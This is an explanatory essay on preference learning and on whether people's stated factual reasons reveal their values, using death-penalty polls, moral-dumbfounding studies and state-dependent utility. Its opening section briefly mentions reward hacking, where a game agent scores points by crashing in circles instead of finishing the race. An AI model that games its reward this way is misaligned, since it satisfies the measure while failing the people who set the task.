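# Stated factual reasons as evidence of values in preference learning

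## Preference learning and the reasons people give

Preference learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system, called a preference learner, infers what people want from their choices, ratings and words. The learner usually stores its result as a reward function, a numerical model of how much a person values each outcome. Engineers then use the reward function to steer another system, such as a robot, a route planner or a chatbot.

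People often support their views with factual claims. They may favor the death penalty "because it deters murder", or oppose a new road because it will bring more traffic. A stated factual reason is an empirical claim that someone offers as the ground for a choice or judgment. Sometimes the view does depend on the claim, and the person would change their mind on learning that it was false. In other cases they would hold the view regardless, and only thought of the claim when asked why. A preference learner should draw quite different conclusions in these two cases, even though the person's words can be exactly the same.

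### Learning from behaviour

Engineers use learned reward functions because they are bad at writing them by hand. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) points out that it is unclear how to express "scramble an egg" as a function of a robot's sensor readings, and that a rough attempt will often produce a robot that scores well without doing what its designers wanted. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) cites a boat-racing game in which the trained agent never finished the course because it found a bug that let it score points by crashing in circles.

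Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward function and searches for the behaviour that collects the most reward. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), which Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced in 2000, starts from observed behaviour and searches for a reward function that would explain it. To apply it to a record of taxi trips, an analyst describes each stretch of road by a few features, such as length and speed limit, and guesses how much drivers care about each one. A program then works out which routes drivers with those preferences would take, adds up the features along them, and compares the totals with those of the real trips. If the real drivers covered fewer slow miles than the simulated ones, the program raises the penalty on slow miles and tries again, until the totals match. According to the survey *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat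 and Rust, 2026), an early version of this method correctly predicted nearly 80% of the routes in a held-out sample of Pittsburgh taxi trips. The largest real-world application Rawat and Rust know of is in Google Maps, where engineers fitted a 360-million-parameter model to 110 million trips and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24%.

### The choice rule

The step where the program works out what a driver "would" do needs an assumption about how wants turn into actions. Nobody takes the best route every time, so an assumption of perfect choice would fail on the first odd trip in the data. The usual assumption is softer. People choose an option more often the more reward it brings them, and how sharply they favour the better option depends on a noise setting, σ:

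P(x) = exp(R(x)/σ) / Σ exp(R(y)/σ)

Here R(x) is the reward of option x, and the sum runs over all the options y that the person could have taken. Computer scientists call this rule softmax; economists, who reached the same formula by a separate road, call it the multinomial logit. With two options it reduces to the logistic form:

P(x over y) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(R(x) − R(y))/σ))

Only the difference in reward matters, so adding ten points to every option leaves the choice probabilities unchanged. With σ set to 1, the person picks each option half the time when the difference is zero, and picks the better option 73% of the time when the difference is 1 and 88% of the time when it is 2. As σ shrinks towards zero, the chance of picking the better option approaches 100%. Christiano and colleagues compare the rule to Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between two players' ratings predicts how often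 one beats the other.

When a choice has consequences over time, R(x) is the immediate reward plus the value of each situation that might follow, weighted by how likely the chooser thinks that situation is. Most IRL work assumes that these beliefs match the real probabilities, which economists call rational expectations. Suppose that a driver takes the coast road every morning because she wrongly believes the bridge is shut. A learner that has correct information about the bridge and assumes rational expectations will treat her as knowing that it is open, and infer that she likes the coast.

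The noise term doesn't correct the inference, because random slips average out over a few hundred trips while a false belief pushes the choice the same way each morning. Armstrong and Mindermann list false beliefs among the systematic ways people depart from rational choice, and they warn that repeated mistakes mislead a learner that models only random ones. They also prove, more generally, that behaviour alone can't determine what a person values, which a later section covers. Rawat and Rust call rational expectations a strong and possibly dubious assumption.

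### Learning from comparisons

Many tasks are hard to demonstrate but easy to judge. For example, hardly anyone can steer a simulated robot with many joints through a backflip, but anyone can say which of two attempts looked more like one. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) makes use of this by training a model on comparisons or ratings of its outputs, which come from annotators, who are usually paid contractors.

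Christiano and colleagues showed annotators pairs of video clips, one or two seconds long, and asked which was better. Annotators could also call the two equal or say that they couldn't compare them. The learner fitted a neural network to these answers with the logistic rule above, so that the clips people preferred got higher rewards, and a second program trained the robot or game player to maximise the predicted reward. These steps ran at the same time, so annotators kept judging new behaviour. About an hour of human judgment was enough to teach a simulated robot a backflip. The researchers assumed that 10% of answers were random, since people make some mistakes however obvious the better clip is. This assumption allows for slips of attention, but not for an annotator who is consistently wrong about what the clip shows.

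Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, applied the same idea to GPT-3, OpenAI's language model, in three steps. A team of about 40 contractors first wrote examples of good answers, and the researchers trained the model to imitate them. Contractors then ranked between four and nine of the model's answers to each prompt, and the researchers split each ranking into pairs and trained a reward model on the pairs. For a prompt q, a preferred answer w and a rejected answer l, the training penalty is

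−log [ 1 / (1 + exp(−(R(q, w) − R(q, l)))) ]

which is small when the reward model already gave the preferred answer a clear lead and large when it had the order wrong. In the last step the researchers tuned the language model to produce answers that score well, with a penalty for drifting too far from where it started.

Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes a later family of direct methods, which train the language model on the comparisons without a separate reward model. The best known, direct preference optimization, still uses the logistic rule. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a current textbook, also still teaches reward modelling with that rule as part of the RLHF pipeline, under the name Bradley–Terry, after the statisticians who proposed it in 1952.

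Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that their procedure fits the model to the "stated preferences of a specific group of people", mostly their contractors and themselves, and that the prompts occasionally touch on controversial subjects. A contractor comparing two answers about capital punishment might pick the one that defends it because it mentions that executions deter murder, which he believes. The reward model receives the prompt, the two answers and his pick. The penalty above has no term for his beliefs, so his view of the facts and his view of justice both affect the same number.

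### Where stated reasons come in

Annotators often write down why they chose. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer3-Preference*, collected more than 40,000 comparisons of chatbot answers from over 6,400 annotators. At least three people rated each pair on a scale from "much better" for one answer to "much better" for the other, and each wrote a justification of 10 to 50 words. The conventional reward models that the team trained on this data learn from the scores, and the logistic penalty does not use the justifications.

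When cleaning their data, Wang and colleagues dropped a pair if even the three annotators who agreed most closely were still far apart, reasoning that the task was probably too subjective or that annotators had missed something important. In other words, either the annotators wanted different things or some of them had the facts wrong. A score can't distinguish these two cases, and dropping the pair avoids the need to. A written reason at least offers a hint, if it can be trusted.

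Other projects ask for the reason more directly. The guidelines in *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) required each of 16 annotators to pick one of two long research reports and fill in a field headed "Dominant Reason". In the sample entry, the reason is that one report covers two more of the requested sub-questions and the other contradicts itself on the timeline. Reasons like these are the easy case, because anyone with both reports can check the factual claims and hardly anybody disputes the value behind them. That value is that a report should answer what it was asked and not contradict itself.

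Sometimes a language model generates the reason for a person's choice. For *Learning a Canonical Basis of Human Preferences from Binary Ratings* (2025), researchers gave GPT-4o a user's question, two answers and the user's choice, and prompted it for the reason behind the choice. Repeating this for 18,319 choices produced an initial list of 4,469 written preferences. The users did not state these reasons themselves, though the descriptions may sound like something they would have said.

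People also give factual reasons in ordinary talk. A chatbot user writes "cut the second paragraph, our readers already know this", which attaches a factual reason to an instruction. A pollster asks whether people favour a policy and then asks why. Chat logs and survey answers used to model a person will include many reasons about crime, medicine, schools and taxes, where people disagree about both facts and values.

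### The death penalty example

The death penalty gives a compact version of the problem. Write a person's support for it as

S = d·L + r

where d is the deterrence the person believes in (murders prevented, on whatever scale), L is the weight the person puts on lives saved, and r is the weight on desert, meaning the view that murderers deserve to die whatever the effect on anyone else. S plays the part of the reward difference in the logistic rule: above zero the person leans towards keeping the death penalty, and below zero towards abolishing it. The formula leaves out wrongful executions, cost and much else that people care about, which would come in as further terms.

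The formula splits support into something a person believes, d, and two things a person values, L and r. New evidence can show that d is wrong in a way that it can't for L or r.

Person A cares about the death penalty only as a means of saving lives, so r = 0. Person B cares only about desert, so L = 0 on this question. Both believe, to the same degree, that executions deter murder. Asked why they support the death penalty, both say "because it deters murder". The table adds a Person C, who cares about both saving lives and desert, and uses σ = 1. The last two columns are calculated as if the true deterrent effect were zero, which is an assumption for the arithmetic and not a criminological finding.

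| | d | L | r | S | Chance of supporting | S if d were 0 | Chance of supporting then |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person A | 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 88% | 0 | 50% |
| Person B | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 88% | 2 | 88% |
| Person C | 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 88% | 1 | 73% |

While d stays the same, the three people vote alike, would rank a pair of chatbot answers on the subject alike, and give the same reason. Once d changes, Person A becomes indifferent, and any further drawback, even the expense of the trials, would make A opposed, while Person B's position stays the same.

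Someone who says "I support it because it deters murder" claims both that executions deter murder and that their support rests on this. A learner with access to good research can check the first claim, but that research can't show whether deterrence is an operative reason for the speaker, meaning one without which they would have judged differently. It is operative for Person A but not for Person B, who may sincerely think it is and so need not be lying.

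Suppose the learner has good grounds to think d is too high. It could correct d, recompute S and act on the corrected preference, which is the one it predicts the person would have if true beliefs replaced the false ones. Done properly, this serves all three people, since Person B's corrected preference is the same as B's old one. But a learner that takes the stated reason at face value will model Person B as another Person A, attribute all of S to d·L, and conclude that B is now indifferent. It will have discarded B's view about what murderers deserve as if it were a factual mistake.

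Or it could keep the judgment as given and try to satisfy S. That is right for Person B, but for Person A it locks in a policy that A supports only because of an error A would want to hear about.

Or it could ask, "Would you still support it if it turned out to deter nobody?" If both know their own views, A says no, or hesitates, and B says yes. But asking takes time, and Christiano's contractors spent three to five seconds on an average comparison. The reply is also another statement about the person's own reasons, which B has already got wrong once. So whether the learner should correct, keep or ask depends on whether the speaker is A or B, which it can't tell from the sentence they share.

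## Reasons, justifications and rationalizations

### Six residents and one sentence

Person A and Person B used "because it deters murder" in two different ways. People also use sentences of this form in several other ways, which are easiest to see when different speakers say the same words. Suppose a council plans a road through a wood, and six residents each tell a reporter, "I'm against it because it will bring more traffic."

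Ruth lives where the proposed road would come out, and she objects to it only because of the noise. She would support it if someone convinced her that it would take lorries off her street, so her operative reason is traffic.

Tom wants to keep the wood because he walks his dog there. He knows this is his reason, but he also knows that the planning committee cares more about traffic than about dogs, so he talks about traffic. He believes what he says. He is offering a justification, meaning a consideration he expects to matter to his audience, and he would happily tell a friend about the dog walks.

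Helen can't stand the mayor, and disliked the plan as soon as she heard it was his. She only looked for a reason when the reporter asked for one, and traffic was the first respectable one she found. Her reason is a rationalization, a justification she came up with afterward for a judgment she had reached on other grounds. She now thinks traffic is what bothers her about the plan.

Frank signed a petition against the road because a neighbour he likes was holding the clipboard. He never noticed this, and when the reporter asks why he signed, he says it was the traffic. This is confabulation, a sincere but false account of why someone did or chose something. Helen is confabulating too, once she believes her own story. Rationalization differs in that it serves to make a judgment look right and some people do it knowingly, whereas confabulation is a mistake about oneself that need not defend anything.

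Joan loves the wood as much as Tom does. She read two traffic forecasts, accepted the gloomy one at once, and searched the cheerful one until she found a flaw. She has a motivated belief, a factual belief that she holds partly because it supports what she values.

Carl sits on the council for a party that opposes the road. He doubts that traffic will rise, but he follows his colleagues in saying it will. The reporter can learn from this insincere statement which side he is on, but nothing about his view of the facts.

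The term "motivated belief" describes how someone came to hold a belief, and such a belief can still be their operative reason for acting. For example, a man who likes seafood might persuade himself too easily that fish feel no pain, but still give up fish if he stopped believing it.

| Speaker | Kind of statement | Could the speaker be wrong about the traffic? | Is the speaker wrong about themselves? | Still against the road if it brought no traffic? |
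|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | Operative reason | Yes | No | No |
| Tom | Justification offered to others | Yes | No | Yes |
| Helen | Rationalization | Yes | Yes, about why she objects | Yes |
| Frank | Confabulation | Yes | Yes, about why he signed | He would have signed anyway |
| Joan | Motivated belief | Yes, and her way of reading makes it likelier | Partly, about why the evidence convinces her | Yes, because of the wood |
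| Carl | Insincere or partisan statement | He doesn't believe the claim | No | Yes |

Philosophers draw a related distinction between justifying and motivating reasons. A justifying reason is a fact that counts in favour of doing something, even if nobody has noticed it. A motivating reason is a consideration that someone acts on, and it may be false. If a cake contains nuts, a guest with a nut allergy has a justifying reason to refuse it. If she refuses only because she wrongly thinks the cake is stale, her motivating reason is its supposed staleness. A good traffic forecast would show whether the residents have a justifying reason to oppose the road, and the answer would be the same for all six, but the forecast can't show what motivates any of them.

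### The counterfactual test

The last column of the table comes from asking whether the person would make the same judgment if the stated fact were false and everything else they believe and want stayed the same. If they would, the stated reason was not operative.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about AI and human rationality, gives a well-known version in *Is That Your True Rejection?* (2008). He kept meeting people who dismissed his views on superintelligence, citing his lack of a PhD. He suspected that they had disliked the idea immediately because it reminded them of science fiction or a doomsday cult, and had looked for a justification afterwards. He uses "true reason" to mean whatever actually decided the rejection when it first occurred.

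Yudkowsky supports the suspicion by pointing out that he has no PhD when he writes about rationality either, and nobody objects to that. This check tests whether people make the same judgment in another case where the same fact holds, so it needs no hypothetical question. He also predicts that if he got a PhD, the critics would say that plenty of people have one and tell him to come back with tenure at a major university. He gives the real example of Eric Drexler, an early advocate of nanotechnology, who spent six years working out the technical details and earned a PhD for it. Yudkowsky has not heard of anyone who had demanded these things and then changed their mind.

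That is thin evidence, since he doesn't mention having asked any of them. One reader of the essay suggested that the objection could have been sincere. Doctoral research in science makes people watch their own models fail repeatedly, so someone who had done it might be slower to believe in superintelligence, and the missing PhD would then be a real reason for doubt.

Yudkowsky's definition concerns the moment of rejection, while the counterfactual test concerns the current judgment, so they can give different answers. Helen turned against the road because of the mayor. Five years later he has retired, she has a child who cycles to school, and she would drop her opposition if she thought the road would be quiet. Her opposition now depends on her expectation of traffic, which played no part in how she formed it. A preference learner that has to predict what she would want with better information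 needs to know what her view depends on now.

A yes-or-no answer also hides partial dependence. Person C, whose support for the death penalty rested partly on deterrence and partly on desert, would probably say "yes, I'd still support it". A learner that concluded from this that deterrence is irrelevant to C would miss that C's chance of supporting the death penalty fell by 15 percentage points.

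### Hard cases

The test fails when someone has two reasons and either would be enough. Person D, for example, scores 2 on deterrence and 2 on desert, so S = 4 and the chance of support is 98%. Removing either reason lowers S to 2, but the chance is still 88%. Removing both lowers it to 50%. Asked about each reason separately, D truthfully answers "I'd still support it" both times. A learner that took each answer to mean the reason didn't matter would conclude that D supports the death penalty for no reason. A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay made the same complaint, that more than one objection may be decisive on its own.

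The remedy is to remove reasons together as well as one at a time. But three reasons give seven combinations to ask about, and five give 31, which is too many for most people to answer.

People also tend to replace refuted reasons. When a supporter of the death penalty learns that it doesn't deter and then says "well, they deserve it anyway", she may have made up the new reason on the spot, or she may have held it all along and thought one reason was enough for a conversation. Replacing a reason is often innocent. A tenant who turns down a flat because it is far from the station, hears that there is a bus outside, and then asks about the rent isn't rationalizing, because nobody lists every requirement at the start. In both cases the judgment survived the refutation, so it didn't depend on the refuted reason alone. Whether it depends on the replacement has to be tested separately. Asking for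 other reasons before refuting the first one helps, because a reason named beforehand can't have been invented to replace it.

American opinion on the death penalty shows something like replacement on a national scale. *Professor traces public support for the death penalty* (1995), a University of Michigan notice about research by Phoebe Ellsworth and Samuel Gross, reports that support rose from 47% in 1966 to nearly three-quarters while belief that the death penalty deters crime fell. Growing faith in deterrence therefore can't explain the rise. Gross and Ellsworth (1994), in *Hardening of the Attitudes*, point to rising crime and the prominence of the issue in elections, and they call for more research on the emotional side of these attitudes. However, national totals don't track individuals, so some people may have given up both the belief and the support while a larger number came to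 support the death penalty on other grounds.

The third difficulty is that a fact can be part of the value itself. Suppose someone refuses to wear a coat "because it's stolen". She would wear it if it were not stolen, so the test correctly identifies the reason as operative. But she may object to theft as such, whereas Ruth cares about traffic only because of the noise and might be satisfied by a quieter road surface. Distinguishing the two cases requires a hypothetical that keeps the fact and removes its consequences, such as whether the woman would wear the coat if its owner never missed it.

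In a 1991 study, Elliot Turiel and colleagues found that people who thought life begins at conception generally opposed abortion, and people who thought it begins later generally did not. Turiel's team treated the belief about when life begins as a factual assumption that shapes the judgment. Haidt (2001), in *The Emotional Dog and Its Rational Tail*, replied that the correlation could equally well arise because a gut feeling against abortion comes first and produces the belief. The belief is also only partly factual, because embryologists can describe what happens at each stage, but when a life that others must protect begins is partly a question of value. Asking an opponent of abortion to imagine that life begins later may therefore amount to asking her to imagine having different values.

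### Asking about deterrence

*Public Opinion and Capital Punishment* (Ellsworth and Ross, 1983) surveyed 500 residents of Northern California about the death penalty, with a response rate of 96%. It found that 58.8% favoured the death penalty, 30.8% opposed it and 10.4% were undecided. When asked, respondents indicated that their attitude would not change if their beliefs about deterrence turned out to be wrong. Most knew little about the factual issues, and respondents tended to endorse every reason that fitted their side. Ellsworth and Ross concluded that the attitude doesn't come from reasoned beliefs and may instead be an emotional expression of how people see themselves ideologically.

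The answer about deterrence doesn't establish this by itself, because Person D would give it too, and D has two good reasons. Endorsing every available reason is stronger evidence. Whether executions deter murder has no obvious connection to whether they cost less than prison, for example, so someone who assessed each factual question separately should expect a few answers to count against their position. If every answer supports it, they probably accepted the factual claims because of their attitude.

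Other polls suggest that facts matter to more people than this. In one American poll, 76% of respondents supported capital punishment, and 52% said they would support it if evidence showed that it didn't deter homicide. By their own account, then, about a third of supporters would change their minds. A Harris Poll of December 2003, which the Death Penalty Information Center reports in *Public Opinion* (2004), found that 69% of Americans supported the death penalty but only 41% believed that it deters crime. So at least 28% supported it without believing in deterrence, which can't have been their reason. In the same poll, only 37% said they would continue to support the death penalty if quite a substantial number of innocent people were convicted of murder.

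The size of that last drop is evidence that respondents were at least attending to the content of the question. If they had simply defended their position against every hypothetical, support should have held up equally well whatever the pollsters asked them to suppose. By their own report, many supporters care more about whether the people executed are guilty than about deterrence.

### Punishing by desert

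Kevin Carlsmith, a social psychologist at Colgate University, tried to infer people's operative reasons for punishing from how they punish. His approach relies on deterrence and desert calling for different sentences. If a thief has a 50% chance of being caught and faces one year in prison, the expected punishment is half a year. If the chance is only 5%, the sentence must be ten years to give the same expected punishment. Someone who punishes to deter should therefore want to know how easily the crime escapes detection, and should be harsher when it does, while someone who punishes because offenders deserve it should want to know how much harm the offender did and whether he meant to.

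As Jarrett reported in *An eye for an eye…* (2006), Carlsmith asked 42 students to imagine that they were responsible for punishing a crime, and recorded what information they sought and what sentences they gave. The students said they valued practical goals such as deterrence, but they were more interested in whether the offender would get what he deserved than in whether he was dangerous or whether the sentence would deter others. "People don't seem to know why they punish," Carlsmith told Eric Jaffe, who covered the work in *Why people punish*.

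*On Justifying Punishment* (Carlsmith, 2008), which used nationally representative samples, found that people supported laws based on deterrence in the abstract but rejected the results when those laws were applied. In the first of its two studies, 133 people assigned punishments that followed desert rather than deterrence, and their stated justifications did not correlate with how retributive their sentences were. A learner that sorted these people by their stated reasons would have learned little or nothing about how they sentence. A sample of this size can miss a correlation below roughly 0.17, but one that weak would be of little use to a learner.

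Carlsmith made a similar argument about interrogation. Officials defend torture as a way to get information, but an experiment he described in *Torture's attraction is not information -- it's retribution* (2008) suggests that people endorse it out of a desire for retribution.

These studies don't show that everyone is wrong about their own reasons. A person can consistently believe that societies should have prisons to deter crime and that each prisoner's sentence should fit what he did. She would then cite deterrence when asked why we punish, and desert when asked how long a sentence should be. Both answers are honest, and each reason may shape her judgment on a different question. So a learner can't infer why someone supports having a punishment at all from the length of the sentences they choose alone. Still, the method has an advantage over the polls because it varies what people have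 to judge and records their judgments, so nobody has to predict their own reaction.

### Moral dumbfounding

The psychologist Jonathan Haidt argued that the reasons people give for their moral judgments are usually post hoc. In his social intuitionist model, a moral judgment usually appears at once as a feeling that something is right or wrong, without any awareness of the steps that led to it. Reasoning follows when someone needs it, and consists mostly of a search for arguments on the side already chosen. Haidt compares the reasoner to a lawyer building a case, rather than to the judge that older theories had pictured. People then pass these arguments on to others, who respond to the feelings the arguments stir up and to the mere fact that their friends hold a view.

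Haidt's model allows for private reasoning that changes a judgment. A person may use logic to override a weak intuition, or may imagine another person's position and acquire a new intuition that competes with the old one. Haidt thinks both are rare. He offers the model as a plausible alternative, not an established fact, and much of the evidence he reviews is not about moral judgment.

Haidt's most famous evidence uses a story about Julie and Mark, a brother and sister who sleep together once on holiday. They use two kinds of contraception, enjoy it, keep it secret, feel closer afterwards and decide not to do it again. Most people immediately call it wrong, then look for reasons. They mention inbreeding, and the interviewer reminds them of the contraception. They say the pair will suffer emotionally, and the interviewer reminds them that the story rules this out. Many end up saying they can't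 explain it but just know it's wrong. Haidt and his colleagues Fredrik Bjorklund and Scott Murphy called this moral dumbfounding, the "stubborn and puzzled maintenance of a moral judgment without supporting reasons".

The interview is in effect a spoken counterfactual test. Each time a subject gives a factual reason, the interviewer takes it away and checks whether the judgment remains. At the start, 20% of the subjects said that what Julie and Mark did was all right. At the end 32% did, so about two-thirds still condemned it after their reasons had apparently been removed.

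The study behind these figures, from 2000, had 31 subjects, all Virginia undergraduates. *Moral Dumbfounding and Moral Judgement* (2018), a doctoral thesis from Limerick, describes it as the only direct evidence for the effect up to then. According to the lecture notes *Moral Dumbfounding*, the study was never published. The notes also quote Haidt and Bjorklund on a second study, in which people had an extra task to hold in mind during the interview. The task made subjects more dumbfounded but didn't change their judgments or how easily they could be persuaded. Haidt's model predicts this result if the task interferes with finding reasons and the judgments don't depend on them.

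Royzman, Kim and Leeman (2015), in *The curious tale of Julie and Mark*, objected that the interviewer had not removed the subjects' factual reasons, because subjects never believed that the incest was harmless. They asked 24 undergraduates to rate how believable parts of the story were, from 0 to 100. The claim that the pair would keep the secret averaged 83, but the claim that sex would not damage their relationship averaged about 25, and the claim that there would be no bad consequences for them or those close to them averaged 20.

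Royzman and colleagues then ran a version of the original interview with 28 students. Of these, 21 condemned the act, and none changed their mind when the interviewer insisted that no harm had occurred or would occur. But the typical number of harm-based reasons they gave dropped from two to none, and 15 at some point chose the option saying that they had no strong reason and just felt it was wrong. When asked whether they could believe that there would be no bad consequences, all 21 said no, although their earlier answers looked like dumbfounding. The researchers pointed out the inconsistency to 17 of them, and all 17 agreed that they should not have withdrawn their reasons. Most of those who could explain why they had done so said that they had felt pressure, or had understood that they were supposed to answer as if no harm had happened. Ten had also cited rules that apply even without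 harm, such as that incest is wrong in itself, and seven of those ten still said they had no strong reason.

A third study with 53 students looked for people who had no reason for their judgment. Only 14 both accepted that the story was harmless and agreed that breaking a moral norm for fun is wrong only if someone gets hurt. Four of the 14 had condemned Julie and Mark. In interviews, one said he had only meant to describe the prevailing norm, one withdrew her judgment, one gave up the principle, and one man kept both his judgment and the principle, though they contradicted each other. Royzman and colleagues give the rate of dumbfounding as 1 in 53. A fairer rate is 1 in 14, because only those 14 could have been dumbfounded, but that sample is too small to show how common the reaction is.

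Royzman and colleagues also found that disbelief about the relationship predicted condemnation better than disgust did. Earlier work by Haidt and colleagues in the United States and Brazil had found that, for other taboo acts, people's emotional reactions predicted their judgments better than their claims about harm did. Neither pattern shows whether the judgment came first, and Royzman and colleagues concede that people may infer harm because they have already decided that an act is wrong. The belief in harm would then be motivated like Joan's, sincerely held but produced by the judgment it supports. They did show that keeping a judgment under a hypothetical proves little unless the person has accepted the hypothetical.

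### The answer is also a self-report

Royzman and colleagues use the example of Cassie, an office worker who eats only dolphin-free tuna, to show what a clean test would require. A colleague offers her a can without the dolphin-free label and assures her that he has checked the brand. If she still refuses it, she may be unreasonable, but she may also doubt his research or have a private rule against gifts from colleagues. She must fully believe him and have no other objection before her refusal can show that concern for dolphins is not her operative reason.

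Surveys rarely check either condition. A respondent who is certain that executions deter murder can say "I'd support it anyway" without having pictured a world in which they don't. He may also want to look steadfast or, like Carl, to show which side he is on. Other respondents will say they would change their minds because that answer sounds reasonable. Both kinds of prediction can be wrong, so experiments that change the belief are a better guide.

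More fundamentally, the test can fail for people who are mistaken about their own reasons. In choice-blindness experiments, people give reasons for choices they never made. When asked whether he would support the death penalty if it deterred nobody, Person B may answer no because of the same mistaken belief about himself that produced his stated reason. The learner then could not distinguish him from Person A. The test works best for people like Tom, who know their own reasons and could have told the learner directly.

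Asking annotators for reasons can also change the preferences it is meant to measure. Haidt cites research by Timothy Wilson and colleagues in which having to search for reasons temporarily changed people's attitudes, so an annotator who has just explained a preference may briefly hold a slightly different one.

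## Why choices alone cannot separate beliefs from values

Choices depend on both beliefs and values, and different combinations of the two can lead to exactly the same choices. A learner that can't trust people's stated reasons, and so watches only what they do, can't tell these combinations apart by watching more choices of the same kind.

### Bets on the weather

Expected utility theory, the standard account of choice under uncertainty, assumes that a person multiplies the worth of each possible outcome by how likely they think it is, adds up the results, and picks the option with the highest total. Suppose an ice-cream seller is indifferent between a ticket that pays £10 if it rains tomorrow and one that pays £10 if it stays dry. He appears to think the chance of rain is one half.

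But he may think the chance is only one third, and value money twice as much on rainy days, when nobody buys ice cream. The table shows the scores of four tickets under both readings. Under the first, a pound is worth 1 unit of utility in any weather. Under the second, it is worth 1.5 units in the rain and 0.75 in dry weather.

| Ticket | Chance of rain 1/2, pound worth the same | Chance of rain 1/3, pound worth double in rain |
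|---|---|---|
| £10 if it rains | 1/2 × 10 = 5 | 1/3 × 15 = 5 |
| £10 if it is dry | 1/2 × 10 = 5 | 2/3 × 7.5 = 5 |
| £4 if it rains, £10 if it is dry | 2 + 5 = 7 | 2 + 5 = 7 |
| £20 if it rains | 1/2 × 20 = 10 | 1/3 × 30 = 10 |

Every ticket has the same total on both readings, so the seller would make the same choices either way. This works with other numbers too, because choices depend only on the product of probability and utility in each state of the world. An observer can replace the probability p(s) of a state with another probability q(s) and multiply the utility of every payoff in that state by p(s)/q(s), and the predicted choices stay the same as long as neither probability is zero.

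The difference matters once the seller's beliefs change. Suppose a forecast he trusts puts the chance of rain at 40%. If a pound is worth the same to him in any weather, the rain ticket now scores 4 and the dry ticket 6, so he wants the dry ticket. If a pound is worth double in the rain, the rain ticket scores 6 and the dry ticket 4.5, so he wants the rain ticket. A learner that has to buy a ticket for him can't work out from his earlier bets which ticket he would want.

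Economists call this the problem of state-dependent utility. Leonard Savage gave conditions under which a person's choices seem to reveal a unique set of probabilities, but the result requires payoffs to be worth the same in every state. *The Problem of State-Dependent Utility* (Baccelli 2019) explains that the rescaled alternatives satisfy the same conditions, so the person's behaviour gives no reason to favour the version with constant utility. It quotes the economist Edi Karni, who calls constant utility a "convention".

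Baccelli illustrates this with an example based on work by Mark Schervish, Teddy Seidenfeld and Joseph Kadane from 1990. Suppose a florin will buy one crown if the government wins an election and two crowns if it loses. A woman is indifferent between winning a crown if the government wins and winning a crown if it loses. An analyst who assumes that a crown is worth the same to her either way will conclude that she thinks the government is equally likely to win or lose. A second analyst sees only her bets in florins. She values a florin twice as much if the government loses, because it will buy twice as many crowns. If this analyst assumes that a florin is worth the same to her either way, he will conclude that she thinks the government has a two-thirds chance of losing. The analysts disagree about her beliefs only because each assumes that a different currency has a constant value to her.

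### Adding hypothetical choices

One way to separate beliefs from values, which Jacques Drèze explored from 1961, is to study people who can influence what happens. If a homeowner can easily prevent a flood by clearing her drains, the amount of insurance at which she stops clearing them shows roughly how bad a flood would be for her. But a voter cannot influence whether executions deter murder.

Baccelli argues that beliefs can sometimes be recovered without such control if people don't follow expected utility theory. In some rival theories, people use different probabilities for different bets, for instance because they assume the worst about each one, so a single rescaling may not work for all the bets at once. Recovering beliefs this way also requires assuming that the worth of a payoff in a given state doesn't depend on which bet it came from. Baccelli concludes that if people do follow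 expected utility theory, their beliefs still can't be recovered from choices.

Other economists add hypothetical choices. Schmeidler and colleagues (1983), in *On State Dependent Preferences and Subjective Probabilities*, showed that an observer can derive beliefs and state-dependent utilities together if people's actual preferences are consistent with the ones they would have under some hypothetical set of odds. Suppose an observer asks the ice-cream seller which ticket he would take if a fair coin decided the weather. If a pound is worth the same to him in any weather, he won't care. If it is worth double in the rain, he will choose the rain ticket until the dry-day prize is raised to £20. That switch tells the observer that money is worth twice as much to him in the rain, and his indifference between the real tickets then implies that he thinks the chance of rain is one third.

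In *Elicitation of Subjective Probabilities When Preferences Are State-Dependent* (1999), Karni designed an experiment to elicit the beliefs of people like the seller. In *An expected utility theory for state-dependent preferences* (2016), Karni and Schmeidler combine a person's ranking of real options with a second ranking, of lotteries over both states and prizes. They require the two rankings to agree within each state.

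Asking "Would you still support it if it deterred nobody?" is meant to elicit the same kind of information, since it fixes the belief by stipulation to show what the person would support based on their values alone. This approach also depends on the assumption that people's hypothetical answers express the values behind their real choices.

### Two ways to reach a score of 8

The death penalty example has the same structure as the seller's bets, with one complication. In the support score S = d·L + r, d is the believed deterrence, and L and r are the weights on lives and desert. The table shows four people with the same score, and what each person's score would be if d were corrected to 0.1.

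| | d | L | r | S now | S after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cares only about lives | 0.8 | 10 | 0 | 8 | 1 |
| Cares only about desert | 0.8 | 0 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Cares about both | 0.8 | 5 | 4 | 8 | 4.5 |
| Believes less in deterrence but cares more about lives | 0.2 | 40 | 0 | 8 | 4 |

With the noise setting σ at 1, all four support the death penalty more than 99.9% of the time.

Measuring the belief isn't enough to determine the values here, as it would be if we found out what the ice-cream seller thinks about rain. An observer who knows for certain that d is 0.8 learns only that 0.8·L + r = 8, and the first three people in the table all satisfy that equation.

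To separate L from r, the observer needs to see the same person's judgment at two levels of belief. Suppose the person's belief in deterrence was 0.3 last year and their score was 3. If their values haven't changed, L is the change in the score divided by the change in the belief, which is (8 − 3)/(0.8 − 0.3) = 10, and r is 0. If the score was instead 8 in both years, L is 0 and r is 8.

### Planners and rewards

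Armstrong and Mindermann consider a learner with unlimited data. It already knows the person's policy, meaning what they would do in every situation, and exactly how the world works, so watching the person longer would teach it nothing.

The learner then has to split the policy π into a reward function R and a planner p. The planner turns the person's wants into actions, and it includes their biases, forgetfulness and false beliefs. A planner and a reward function are compatible with the policy if p(R) = π, meaning that someone with those wants who planned that way would behave exactly as this person does.

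Armstrong and Mindermann prove that every reward function is compatible with every policy, given a suitable planner. This is because, for any policy, there is a planner that produces it whatever the reward function is. Such results are called no-free-lunch theorems because they show that a learner can infer nothing without making some assumption.

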